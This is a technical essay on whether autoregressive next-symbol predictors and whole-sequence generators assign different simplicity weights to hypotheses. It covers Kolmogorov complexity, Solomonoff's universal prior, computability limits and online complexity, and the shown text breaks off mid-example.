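# Does autoregressive factorization change which hypotheses count as simple?

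## Three ways to describe a distribution, and what makes a description short

Autoregressive factorization writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of next-symbol probabilities, each conditional on the symbols before it. Virtually all large language models use this factorization, according to Tewari's (2025) survey of the main families of generative model, *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive, giving more to those with shorter descriptions.

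A probability distribution has many descriptions, including a program that writes out whole sequences and a rule for the next symbol. A hypothesis that is short in one form might be long in the other. Anyone who uses a learner's preference for simplicity to predict what it will believe needs to know whether this happens. Most of the difficulty is in keeping a few definitions separate.

### One distribution, three programs

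One example is a distribution over three bits. The first two are independent fair coin flips, and the third is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. Of the eight three-bit strings, only 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur, each with probability 1/4.

The chain rule of probability reaches the same quarters by another route. For any three variables,

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

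where the vertical bar means "given". For the string 101 the factors are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and their product is 1/4. For 100 the last factor is 0, and so is the product. A sequence of n symbols has n factors. Tewari stresses that this identity is exact, and that approximation comes in only when a modeller does something further, such as letting each symbol depend on the last few symbols alone. The order is free as well. He (2024), in *Autoregressive Models*, lists all six orders for three variables, every one of them valid. In the XOR example they all give the same numbers, because any two of the bits are independent and together fix the third.

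*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of program that can represent a distribution, the generator and the evaluator, and remarks that the choice between them "can sometimes make a tremendous difference". Autoregressive factorization requires a third kind, the predictor.

| Program | Input | Output | For the XOR distribution |
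|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | random bits | a complete string | Read random bits a and b; print a, b, a XOR b |
| Evaluator | a complete string | the probability of that string | Return 1/4 if the number of 1s is even, otherwise 0 |
| Predictor | a prefix | probabilities for the next symbol | Before two bits have appeared, return 1/2 for each value; after a and b, return probability 1 for a XOR b |

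A predictor can be turned into an evaluator or a generator with little extra computation. Multiplying its next-symbol probabilities along a string gives the probability of the string, and repeatedly sampling a symbol and appending it generates a string. The reverse conversions are harder. One can get a next-symbol probability from an evaluator by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that begin with the prefix, but for long strings there are exponentially many. One can get probabilities from a generator by running it on every possible setting of its random bits and counting the outputs, which is easy for the four settings here but infeasible for a thousand bits. Shortcuts exist for some distributions and apparently not for others. Kearns and colleagues found a class with small generators but, under a standard assumption, no small evaluators, while Naor, in *Evaluation May Be Easier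 Than Generation*, found one where evaluation is easier than generation.

### From probabilities to bits

Simplicity priors are defined in terms of bits, so we need to convert probabilities into bits. A code replaces each string with a codeword. For the receiver to know where a codeword stops, no codeword may be the beginning of another. The codeword 0 therefore uses up half of all possible bit streams, because no other codeword can start with 0. In general, a codeword of length ℓ uses up a share of 2^(−ℓ), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The average message is shortest when each string's share equals its probability p, which makes its codeword −log₂ p bits long. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code does better on average. In the XOR example, each possible string has probability 1/4, so its codeword should be 2 bits long. Sending the first two bits of the string achieves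 this, because the receiver can work out the third.

Most probabilities are not powers of two, and rounding every symbol up to a whole number of bits would waste space. Arithmetic coding avoids this by coding the entire sequence as one number, and it requires only a predictor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the first symbol, keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurred, and repeats this for every later symbol. For 101, the first bit narrows the interval to between 1/2 and 1, and the second narrows it to between 1/2 and 3/4. The third bit was certain, so it leaves the interval unchanged. Every binary fraction that begins 0.10 lies in this final interval, so the message is 10. The receiver decodes it by running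 the same predictor and retracing the intervals. The width of the final interval equals the probability p of the sequence, and with exact arithmetic the message exceeds −log₂ p by less than two bits, however long the sequence is.

The log loss of a predictor at one step is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the chain rule becomes

−log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

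The left side is the code length of the whole sequence, and the right side is the total next-symbol log loss. For any string in the XOR example, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits. A predictor that missed the XOR and gave every bit a probability of 1/2 would have a total loss of 3 bits. Kearns and colleagues measure the extra bit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which they describe as the average number of additional bits used by a code built for the wrong distribution. If the predictor instead gave the correct third bit a probability of 0.9, its total loss would be about 2.15 bits.

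Developers train language models to minimize this loss, and Delétang and colleagues conclude that the objective of standard training is maximum compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the same equality to compress text with a language model. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so two programs of different lengths that assign the same probabilities get the same loss on any data. If a learner selects one over the other, something other than the loss determines the choice.

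### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Code lengths of this kind depend on a given distribution, but Kolmogorov complexity does not. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate every other. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds the usual technical condition that each program must mark its own end. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly do not, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself, as a counting argument shows. No algorithm computes K for every string.

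K depends on the choice of machine, but for any two universal machines the values differ by at most a constant C, the same for every string, because a program for one machine runs on the other once a fixed translator precedes it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns against treating this constant as harmless. The difference per symbol between two fixed machines goes to zero as the string grows, but if the machines are chosen after the string, the difference can be arbitrarily large. The three-bit XOR distribution therefore has no meaningful complexity on its own, since some machine has it as a one-bit instruction. Claims about complexity become meaningful for families that grow, such as n − 1 fair bits followed by a last bit that makes the number of 1s even. For this family, a generator, an evaluator and a predictor each need a short loop plus roughly log₂ n bits to state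 n, so all three are about equally short.

Ray Solomonoff built a prior out of these ideas in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is a series of coin flips. A particular input of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs receive most of the weight. The machine may print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure rather than an ordinary probability measure. M is also lower semicomputable, which means that running more inputs for longer approximates M(x) from below, but without showing how large the remaining error is. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Delétang and colleagues present the prior as a mixture of predictors in which a predictor of length ℓ has weight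 2^(−ℓ). The mixture's total log loss on any sequence is then at most ℓ bits more than that predictor's own. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead weights each hypothesis by the probability that random bits spell out any of its encodings, and explains that this differs in substance from counting only the shortest one.

### Three things called simple

The length of the program for a distribution does not determine the length of the code it gives to data. The uniform distribution over thousand-bit strings takes one line to program, yet each sample from it takes a thousand bits to encode. Delétang and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which the code is short but the program is long. They used the predictions of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. The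 standard compressor gzip, given the whole file at once, reached 32.3%. But a receiver needs a copy of Llama 2 to decode the message, and counting its parameters at two bytes each raises the figure to 1,408.9%. A far smaller network of 3.2 million parameters, trained on part of the same text, reached 17.0% without counting its parameters and 17.7% with them.

Among candidate models H for data x, the minimum description length principle picks the one that minimizes L(H) − log₂ P(x | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and −log₂ P(x | H) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. L(H) is hard to define for neural networks. Delétang and colleagues point out that one could count the length of the training script instead of the parameters, if the receiver is willing to repeat the training while decoding. Finzi and colleagues encode the training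 process because storing the weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them. How complex a trained network appears may therefore depend heavily on how its description length is measured.

A rule can have a short description and still be hard for a given learner to find. Suppose a rule computes the parity (odd or even) of some hidden subset of n bits. Its description is short because n bits are enough to specify the subset. Kearns and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for learning distributions generated by simple circuits of parity gates, including the one in the XOR example. But if random errors corrupt a fixed fraction of the answers, finding the subset looks much harder, even though the rule's description is no longer than before. Kearns and colleagues assume that this noisy problem is hard and derive other hardness results from that assumption.

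He makes the milder point that two factorization orders can both be valid while one is easier to learn. He adds that using the same weights at every step is already an inductive bias, meaning it makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. Sterkenburg goes further and argues that "simple" always means simple relative to some method of description, much as "probable" means probable relative to some distribution. On that view, every predictor favours simplicity under some code, so identifying the code is more informative than saying that the predictor favours simplicity.

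### Running time and one-way functions

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time, which no real learner can ignore. An algorithm is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Trying all n-bit strings takes 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

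A one-way function is fast to compute and infeasible to invert on typical outputs. In Finzi and colleagues' definition, someone picks an input x at random and gives f(x) to a polynomial-time algorithm, which succeeds if it returns any input that f maps to the same output. The function is one-way if, for every such algorithm, the chance of success shrinks faster than one over any power of n. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, benwr (2026) gives the familiar example that multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring their product seems to be hard.

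We say "seems" because nobody has publicly proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equaled NP, inverting f would be easy, because checking a proposed input takes one run of f. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November that the question was still open and that most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP. Proving this would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would only show that some problems are hard in the worst case, and a one-way function must be hard to invert in typical cases. Results that rest on one-way functions are therefore conditional, but much of modern encryption depends on the same assumption.

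Without a time limit, a short program for an invertible function f gives a short program for its inverse, which tries inputs until f produces the required output. Finzi and colleagues note that the two complexities then agree up to a constant, but that under a fixed limit on computation, a short program for one direction no longer implies a short program for the other.

Something similar could happen between a generator and a predictor. The chain rule guarantees that the predictor's answers multiply to the generator's output probabilities, but it doesn't limit the length or running time of the programs that compute either. We therefore need to know how long the shortest predictor can be for a distribution whose shortest generator has k bits, first with unlimited time and then with a time limit for each answer. If the difference in length never exceeds a fixed constant, a prior that favors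 short programs treats hypotheses nearly the same way in both forms. If the difference varies greatly from one distribution to the next, a hypothesis that ranks near the top in one form can rank much lower in the other.

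## With unlimited computation, turning a generator into a predictor costs a fixed number of bits

With unlimited computation, a short wrapper program of c₁ bits can turn any generator into a predictor by brute force. A distribution whose shortest generator has k bits therefore has a predictor of at most k + c₁ bits, where c₁ is the same for every distribution. Another wrapper, c₂ bits long, turns any predictor into a generator. These two wrappers are the best argument that factorization makes no difference to simplicity.

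### How the wrappers work

Suppose that a generator G reads fair coin flips one at a time, writes its output from left to right without erasing any symbol, and with probability 1 writes forever. Given a prefix x, the wrapper finds the probability that the next symbol is 1 as follows.

1. Pick a number L and run G on each of the 2^L possible strings of L coin flips. Stop each run when G needs another flip, or when it reaches a step limit that grows with L.
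2. Discard every run whose output contradicts x. Among all 2^L runs, let s₁ be the share whose output begins with x1, s₀ the share whose output begins with x0, and u the share whose output agrees with x but is still too short to show the next symbol.
3. The unfinished runs could go either way, so the true probability of a 1 after x lies between s₁/(s₁ + s₀ + u) and (s₁ + u)/(s₁ + s₀ + u).
4. If that interval is wider than the permitted error, increase L and start again.

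A generator can produce independent bits, each 1 with probability 1/3, by reading coin flips two at a time. It writes 1 for two tails, 0 for one head and one tail, and nothing for two heads, in which case it reads two more flips. For the first symbol, L = 2 gives s₁ = 1/4, s₀ = 1/2 and u = 1/4, so the probability of a 1 is between 1/4 and 1/2. With L = 4 the interval is 5/16 to 6/16, and with L = 10 it is 341/1024 to 342/1024. After the prefix 1, ten flips only narrow the probability that the next symbol is 1 to between 0.327 and 0.345, because fewer runs agree with the prefix and more of those are unfinished. The number of runs doubles with every extra flip, which does not matter when computation is unlimited.

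The wrapper holds a copy of G and runs it. The wrapper's own code contains no information about G, so it is the same length whether G is fifty bits long or fifty million.

Step 4 ends only because u shrinks to zero. If G had a positive probability of never producing more output, u might not shrink to zero, and no general test can distinguish a run that has stopped producing output from one that is slow. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, makes the same distinction for functions in general. A program that can approximate a function from above and below can stop once the two approximations are close enough. No such stopping rule exists for a function that is only lower semicomputable, such as the universal prior, and the predictor derived from that prior is not even lower semicomputable.

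The other wrapper samples symbol by symbol. To draw a bit that is 1 with probability p, it reads coin flips as the binary digits of a random number r between 0 and 1 while the predictor computes p to increasing precision. It writes 1 once the known digits show that r is below p, or 0 once they show that r is above p. The procedure runs forever only if r equals p, which has probability zero.

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, gives the general statement: computable predictors correspond exactly to computable probability measures, provided that every finite string has positive probability. This condition is needed because a distribution does not determine what to predict after a string of probability 0. For example, one rule predicts 0 and 1 with their observed frequencies so far, starting from 1/2 for each. After a single 0, it gives probability 1 to every later symbol being 0,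 and likewise for 1, so multiplying its predictions gives probability 1/2 to the sequence of all 0s and 1/2 to the sequence of all 1s. After 01, which has probability 0, the rule predicts each symbol with probability 1/2, but the distribution does not determine this prediction.

A generator and a predictor for the same distribution can look very different. For example, one generator picks a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then flips that coin forever. After t symbols, of which m were 1s, the matching predictor gives the next symbol a probability of (m + 1)/(t + 2) of being 1, without using a bias. For the string 1101, its factors are 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, with product 1/20. Sterkenburg also gives a direct formula for the probability of a whole string, the product of the factorials of its numbers of 0s and 1s divided by (t + 1)!, which also gives 1/20. Deriving the (m + 1)/(t +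 2) rule from the generator takes some calculus. The wrapper produces a correct, short predictor without that calculus, but the predictor is extremely slow.

### Which rankings survive the change

Write G(H) for the length of the shortest generator of a hypothesis H and P(H) for the length of its shortest predictor. The wrappers guarantee that

P(H) ≤ G(H) + c₁ and G(H) ≤ P(H) + c₂.

Now suppose that A's shortest generator is more than c₁ + c₂ bits shorter than B's. Then P(A) ≤ G(A) + c₁ < G(B) − c₂ ≤ P(B), so A also has the shorter predictor. The same reasoning works from predictors to generators. Smaller gaps have no such protection. With illustrative values of c₁ = 300 and c₂ = 200, the bounds for three hypotheses are these:

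| Hypothesis | Shortest generator | Range for the shortest predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 bits | 800 to 1,300 bits |
| B | 1,600 bits | 1,400 to 1,900 bits |
| C | 1,400 bits | 1,200 to 1,700 bits |

A's generator is 600 bits shorter than B's. Because this difference exceeds 500 bits, A must also have the shorter predictor. A's generator is only 400 bits shorter than C's, so the order could reverse, for example if A's shortest predictor has 1,300 bits and C's has 1,200. A prior that gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the minus its length would then favour A over C by a factor of 2^400 if it used generator lengths, but C over A by a factor of 2^100 if it used predictor lengths. The bounds allow this reversal but don't show that it happens for any particular pair of hypotheses.

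The sizes of c₁ and c₂ depend on the machine. In an ordinary programming language, each wrapper is at most a page of code. On a universal machine with a built-in instruction for either conversion, that wrapper might take only a couple of bits. Going from generators to predictors is therefore much like switching universal machines, and Kolmogorov complexity is already defined only up to an unknown constant that depends on the choice of machine.

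### Random programs and weighted mixtures

The universal prior has two standard definitions that resemble the two formats. In Solomonoff's, a universal machine reads coin flips as a program and writes out a sequence, like a generator. In Levin's, the prior is a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures νᵢ,

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

where every weight wᵢ is positive and the weights add up to at most 1. One can use this sum to predict step by step. After each symbol, multiply every hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, rescale the weights, and average the hypotheses' next predictions. Sterkenburg works through the algebra and finds that the average is equal to ξ(x1)/ξ(x), the ratio one gets from the whole-sequence probabilities.

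Levin's and Solomonoff's definitions had long been known to agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that they define exactly the same set of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string. One direction comes from looking at how a universal machine reads its input. The input begins with a codeword for some machine Tᵢ, and the remaining bits go to Tᵢ as its own input. If the codeword has ℓᵢ bits, coin flips spell it out with probability 2^(−ℓᵢ). The rest of the flips then make Tᵢ write something beginning with x with a probability that we can call νᵢ(x). Adding up over all machines gives

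M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓᵢ) νᵢ(x),

and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some machine, so this is one of Levin's mixtures. Running a random program amounts to picking a hypothesis at random and then sampling from it.

For the other direction, Wood and colleagues start from arbitrary lower semicomputable weights and build a machine that reproduces them. They split each weight into powers of two and give each piece a codeword of the corresponding length. A weight of 3/8, for example, is 1/4 + 1/8, so its hypothesis gets a codeword of two bits and another of three. Because the weights total at most 1, the codewords can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. Coin flips then select each hypothesis with probability exactly equal to its weight. The published proof assumes that the resulting machine is universal. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic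 Probability*, noticed that a list containing every semimeasure need not contain every machine, and repaired the gap by placing a universal machine at a suitable point in the list.

Sterkenburg also showed that the set of priors stays the same if the universal machines' input bits come from another computable source instead of the coin. The source must give every machine's codeword positive probability and no single infinite sequence positive probability. He calls the combined result a representation theorem, after Bruno de Finetti's theorem that treating the order of observations as irrelevant is equivalent to mixing over coins of unknown bias. He interprets this as showing that choosing a universal machine is the same as choosing prior weights for the hypotheses.

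At this level, there is no separate "autoregressive universal prior". Any prior defined with random programs can also be defined as a weighted mixture, and both definitions give the same next-symbol probabilities.

### What a low weight costs

A hypothesis ν with weight w adds w·ν(x) to the mixture's probability for every string x, so ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w.

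By the chain rule, the term on the left is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log₂ ν(x) is the log loss of the hypothesis ν. The mixture's regret, its excess loss over ν, is therefore at most −log₂ w bits. Sterkenburg emphasizes that this holds on every sequence, even if ν is unrelated to how the data arose.

Suppose that a hypothesis has a 1,000-bit generator and a 1,300-bit predictor, and that its weight falls from 2^(−1,000) to 2^(−1,300) when we measure predictors instead of generators. The upper bound on regret then rises from 1,000 bits to 1,300. The extra 300 bits are a total for the entire sequence, so over a million symbols they average 0.0003 bits per symbol.

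Hutter gives a related bound, due to Solomonoff, on errors in the predicted probabilities. If binary data come from a computable distribution of complexity K, the expected sum of squared differences between the universal predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.35K, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, K = 1,000 allows a total of about 347, enough for an error of 0.1 on some 35,000 predictions. Another 300 bits of complexity would allow roughly 10,000 more such errors. Because the total is finite, the errors must eventually shrink toward zero in either format.

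The proof requires the chain rule to hold exactly, so Hutter warns against replacing M(x) with 2^(−K(x)), the weight of the single shortest program for x. The two are roughly equal for whole strings, but an unknown constant in K(x0) and K(x1) is large enough to outweigh the difference between two possible next symbols.

### Equal predictions from unequal beliefs

So far we have treated two priors as the same if they give every sequence the same probability. Someone who cares which hypotheses a prior favours might reject that standard, because different weights on hypotheses can add up to the same sequence probabilities.

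*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* considers a hypothesis ν that is an even mixture of two others, ν₀ and ν₁. Three priors then make the same predictions: one that gives weight 1/3 to each hypothesis, one that gives 1/2 to ν₀ and 1/2 to ν₁, and one that puts all its weight on ν. Suppose that ν₀ writes only 0s, ν₁ writes only 1s, and the first symbol is 0. All three priors now predict 0s forever, but the probability of ν₀ is 2/3 under the first, 1 under the second, and 0 under the third, which gave ν₀ no separate weight to begin with. Under the third prior, the learning takes place within ν, whose prediction for the next symbol has changed from even odds to a certain 0.

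This ambiguity occurs throughout the universal prior, because the semimeasures in the mixture include universal mixtures of all the others. Weight can move from one of these mixtures to its components without changing any prediction. A commenter on the post objected that such differences are only notation, since what we call a hypothesis doesn't matter if the predictions agree. The post's author had first called the difference practical, then withdrew the word but maintained that the difference could matter for proposed agents that use the posterior weights directly.

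Forecasts depend only on the total probability of each sequence. Claims about which hypothesis a learner considers most probable also depend on how that total is divided among hypotheses, so the constant-cost argument supports them less well. The post shows that under its own prior, which counts all of a hypothesis's encodings, changing the universal machine can change the hypotheses' weights by more than any constant factor, even though the resulting sequence probabilities stay within a constant factor.

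The same ambiguity undermines an attempt to single out the best weights. Hutter had argued that weights of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the complexity of a hypothesis's number in a list, are optimal because no other permitted weighting exceeds them by more than a constant factor. They therefore give the best possible regret bound, up to a constant. Sterkenburg concludes that this optimality is meaningless, because every universal prior can be written with weights that have it. The mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is itself a hypothesis in the list, so any universal prior gives it positive weight. Distributing that weight over the mixture's components gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(i)) without changing the predictions.

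### When there are too few data to outweigh the constant

A fixed number of bits is negligible only when the data provide many more bits of evidence. For hypotheses A and C, the generator format favours A by 400 bits and the predictor format, in the unlucky case, favours C by 100. If the data favour C by 0.1 bits of log loss per symbol, a learner that weighs predictors prefers C from the start, while a learner that weighs generators prefers A for the first 4,000 symbols. If the data favour A at the same rate, the two learners disagree for the first 1,000 symbols. The change of format can therefore decide which hypothesis a learner prefers when the history is short, or for as long as the data do not distinguish the hypotheses.

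A bound on total loss also does not force two universal priors to agree step by step. Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there are another machine and an infinite sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge, even though their total losses on it differ by no more than a constant. Such sequences are hard to construct, and the proof uses one that Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik built for another purpose. For data from a computable distribution, however, both predictors converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

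The constants would be meaningful if everyone accepted one machine as natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find such a machine by letting universal machines emulate one another at random and looking for the long-run average, but no such average exists. Solomonoff hoped for years to remove the dependence on the choice of machine, but eventually accepted that choice as a way to include prior information. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests that the fewer observations people have, the more they should trust the priors evolution has given them, which may suit our world better. Anyone who uses "simple hypotheses are likely" to predict what a particular learner will do with limited data should therefore first show that the gap in complexity exceeds the number of bits needed for translation.

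### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg raises a more basic doubt about reasoning from the universal prior. Its supporters often present it as a vindication of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, because it favours sequences with short programs and its predictions provably converge to the truth. He thinks this argument is circular: "We got out what we put in, after all." By the representation theorem, the predictors with this simplicity bias are exactly the mixtures over all semicomputable hypotheses, so they assume a semicomputable source. By the convergence theorem, they do well if the source is semicomputable.

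The proofs use dominance, which means that for each hypothesis ν there is a positive constant w with M(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for every x. Dominance requires every hypothesis to have some weight, but simple hypotheses need not have more. Sterkenburg's result about replacing the coin illustrates this. If the source produces 1s with probability 0.9, an input of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, while the one-bit input 0 has a probability of 0.1. Shorter inputs are no longer always more probable, yet machines with this source define the same set of priors. He infers that the link between probability and short programs is a feature of one way of writing the prior down.

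Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure and alter it so that the first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The result still dominates every hypothesis, so the convergence proofs still apply. But no universal machine fed coin flips produces it, because some programs print nothing, so the probabilities of the two first symbols sum to less than 1. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra structure of Solomonoff's priors helps prediction.

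The critique succeeds against the claim that the theorems justify Occam's razor, but the weights still matter because they set the regret bound. A hypothesis with weight 2^(−10) has a far better guarantee than one with weight 2^(−10,000). The weights add up to at most 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above any given level. Hutter's comparison also implies that no lower semicomputable weighting can raise a hypothesis above 2^(−K(i)) by more than a constant factor. Some preference for short descriptions is therefore unavoidable in the long run. Sterkenburg would answer that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so this rules out very little about any particular finite set of hypotheses.

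His point applies to the choice between generators and predictors. A prior over computable distributions dominates every hypothesis it contains, whether it weights them by their shortest generators or their shortest predictors, so the convergence theorems apply in both cases. Where the two priors rank a pair of hypotheses differently, the theorems give no reason to trust one ranking over the other.

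## When separate predictors for separate steps cost more than one program

A fixed-length wrapper can turn a generator into a predictor only if the distribution is computable, and the universal prior is not computable. So even with unlimited computation, a joint distribution can have a description without there being an equally good description of its separate steps.

### The universal prior and its predictions

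A program that estimates M(x) from below never lowers its estimate as it runs more inputs. But the predicted probability that a 1 follows x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can fall even though the estimates of both numbers only rise. Suppose the estimates are 0.03 for M(x1) and 0.04 for M(x), which gives a ratio of 0.75. If the program then finds many inputs that print x0, the estimate of M(x) might rise to 0.10 while that of M(x1) stays at 0.03, and the ratio falls to 0.3. The ratio eventually settles, but we can't tell when it has by watching it.

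No other procedure avoids this. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that although M is lower semicomputable, no program can approximate its next-symbol probabilities from below or from above. They are only limit computable, which means that some program's successive estimates converge to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

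This cannot happen with a proper probability measure. Its probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to 1, so once the lower estimates add up to 0.99, each is within 0.01 of its true value. A lower semicomputable measure is therefore computable, and so are its conditional probabilities. The argument fails for M because some inputs stop producing output, which leaves its total short of 1 by an unknown amount. Solomonoff proposed rescaling the next-symbol probabilities so that they add up to 1. Leike and Hutter show that this makes the joint probabilities harder to compute, so that both they and the conditional probabilities are only limit computable.

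Sterkenburg has a short proof that the universal predictor's predictions are not lower semicomputable. If a program could approximate from below the probability p that the predictor gives to a 1, one could build a sequence as follows.

1. Approximate p after each of the prefixes 1, 11, 111 and so on, all in parallel, until one of the estimates exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because the sequence of all 1s is computable and the universal predictor converges to the right answer on every computable sequence.
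2. Write down that prefix, followed by a 0.
3. Extend the result with more 1s and search in the same way for the next place where p exceeds 1/2. There must be one, because any finite string followed by endless 1s is also computable.
4. Write a 0 there, and go on like this forever.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. Yet infinitely often, the predictor assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1 just before a 0 appears. It therefore fails to converge on this sequence, which contradicts its known convergence on computable sequences. Step 1 depends on the supposition that the probability can be estimated from below. Such an estimate never decreases, so once it passes 1/2 it stays above 1/2. An estimate that merely converges could pass 1/2 and later fall, which would put the 0 in the wrong place.

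The proof uses only the universal predictor's convergence on every computable sequence, so no predictor with lower semicomputable next-symbol probabilities can converge on all of them. This matters for anyone who wants a prior over "all hypotheses". If the hypotheses are lower semicomputable joint semimeasures, their weighted mixture is also one, so the class contains its own universal element. If the hypotheses are instead rules with lower semicomputable next-symbol probabilities, their mixture gives positive weight to every computable sequence and therefore converges on all of them. No rule in the class can do that, so the mixture is outside the class. The class of rules is also smaller, because multiplying such next-symbol probabilities always gives a lower semicomputable joint semimeasure, but M is a lower semicomputable joint semimeasure whose next-symbol probabilities are not lower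 semicomputable.

Sterkenburg doubts that lower semicomputable joint semimeasures are a natural account of the possible prediction methods. Anyone who predicts with one has to decide when to stop approximating. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. If no program can make it, nobody can really use the method. Admitting all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because a similar diagonal argument applies to them, using a hypothetical device that determines which programs halt. I find this persuasive as a point about methods that someone could use, though it doesn't affect M's error bounds.

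### Two actors and one play

Using separate programs for different positions of a sequence can also take more bits in total than using one program for the whole sequence. *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* (Bauwens, 2013) introduces the problem with two actors. If their play consists of two separate monologues, together they have as much to memorize as one person learning the whole script. In a dialogue, each actor needs to recall a line only after hearing the other's, but actors who have studied only their own lines can often recite the entire play. Learning half of the lines may therefore be as hard as learning all of them, in which case the two actors together have more to memorize than one person learning the whole script.

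Online complexity gives a precise way to compare separate predictors with one program. It is the length of the shortest program that produces certain symbols of a sequence, each from the symbols before it. The even complexity C_ev(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x₂ when given x₁, x₄ when given x₁x₂x₃, and so on. The odd complexity C_odd(x) is defined the same way for x₁, x₃, x₅ and so on. Bauwens compares their sum with C(x), the complexity of the whole string. For a string of n bits, C(x) differs from K(x) by at most a term of order log n.

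Two programs that take turns can reproduce x, so the sum cannot be smaller than C(x) by more than a logarithmic term. A program for the whole string can play either part, so the sum is at most 2C(x) plus a constant. With a single exchange, the sum always stays near the bottom of this range, because C(x) + C(y|x) equals C(x, y) up to a logarithmic term, where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Bauwens proves that a long dialogue can behave very differently:

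- For any ε > 0, there is an infinite sequence whose long prefixes all have odd and even complexities of at least (1 − ε) times the complexity of the whole prefix. The sum is then nearly 2C(x).
- For another sequence, the sum exceeds C(x) by at least (n/2) log₂(4/3), or about 0.21n bits, minus a logarithmic term. A refined construction raises this to (n/2) log₂(3/2), or about 0.29n.
- In the sequences behind the 2C(x) and 0.21n results, swapping the two bits of every pair removes the excess. One of the two complexities drops to a constant and the other equals C(x) up to a logarithmic term.

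For a million bits, 0.29n is about 290,000 bits, far more than the length of any wrapper program. The excess can never be much above n/2, because a program can list the even bits. Bauwens lowers this upper bound to about 0.491n, but the exact maximum between 0.29n and 0.491n remained unknown. With k predictors instead of two, each may need nearly all the information in x, so the total can approach k times C(x).

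A program that prints x can also supply each next bit, so one shared program of about C(x) bits can handle every position. Separate programs can take more bits in total because they cannot share their contents. A language model applies the same weights at every step, so its description is closer to that of a single shared program. But adding up the complexities of rules for different positions could overestimate the complexity of a sequence by an amount that grows with its length.

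### How a joint distribution outbids two separate predictors

Bauwens explains the 0.21n result with a game between Alice and Bob over a single pair of bits. Alice assigns probabilities to the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, with a total of at most 3/4. Bob keeps one table of probabilities for the first bit and another for the second bit given the first, and multiplies an entry from each to get his probability for a string. Both players may raise their numbers at any time but never lower them, just as an approximation from below can only rise. Alice wins if her final probability for some string is at least Bob's.

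Alice first puts 1/4 on 00 and waits. To exceed 1/4, Bob must raise at least one of his two entries for 00 above 1/2.

- If he first gives more than 1/2 to the first bit being 0, he has less than 1/2 left for a 1 there. Alice puts 1/2 on 11, and Bob can no longer match it.
- If he first gives more than 1/2 to a second 0 after a first 0, he has less than 1/2 left for a 1 in that place. Alice puts 1/2 on 01 and wins there.

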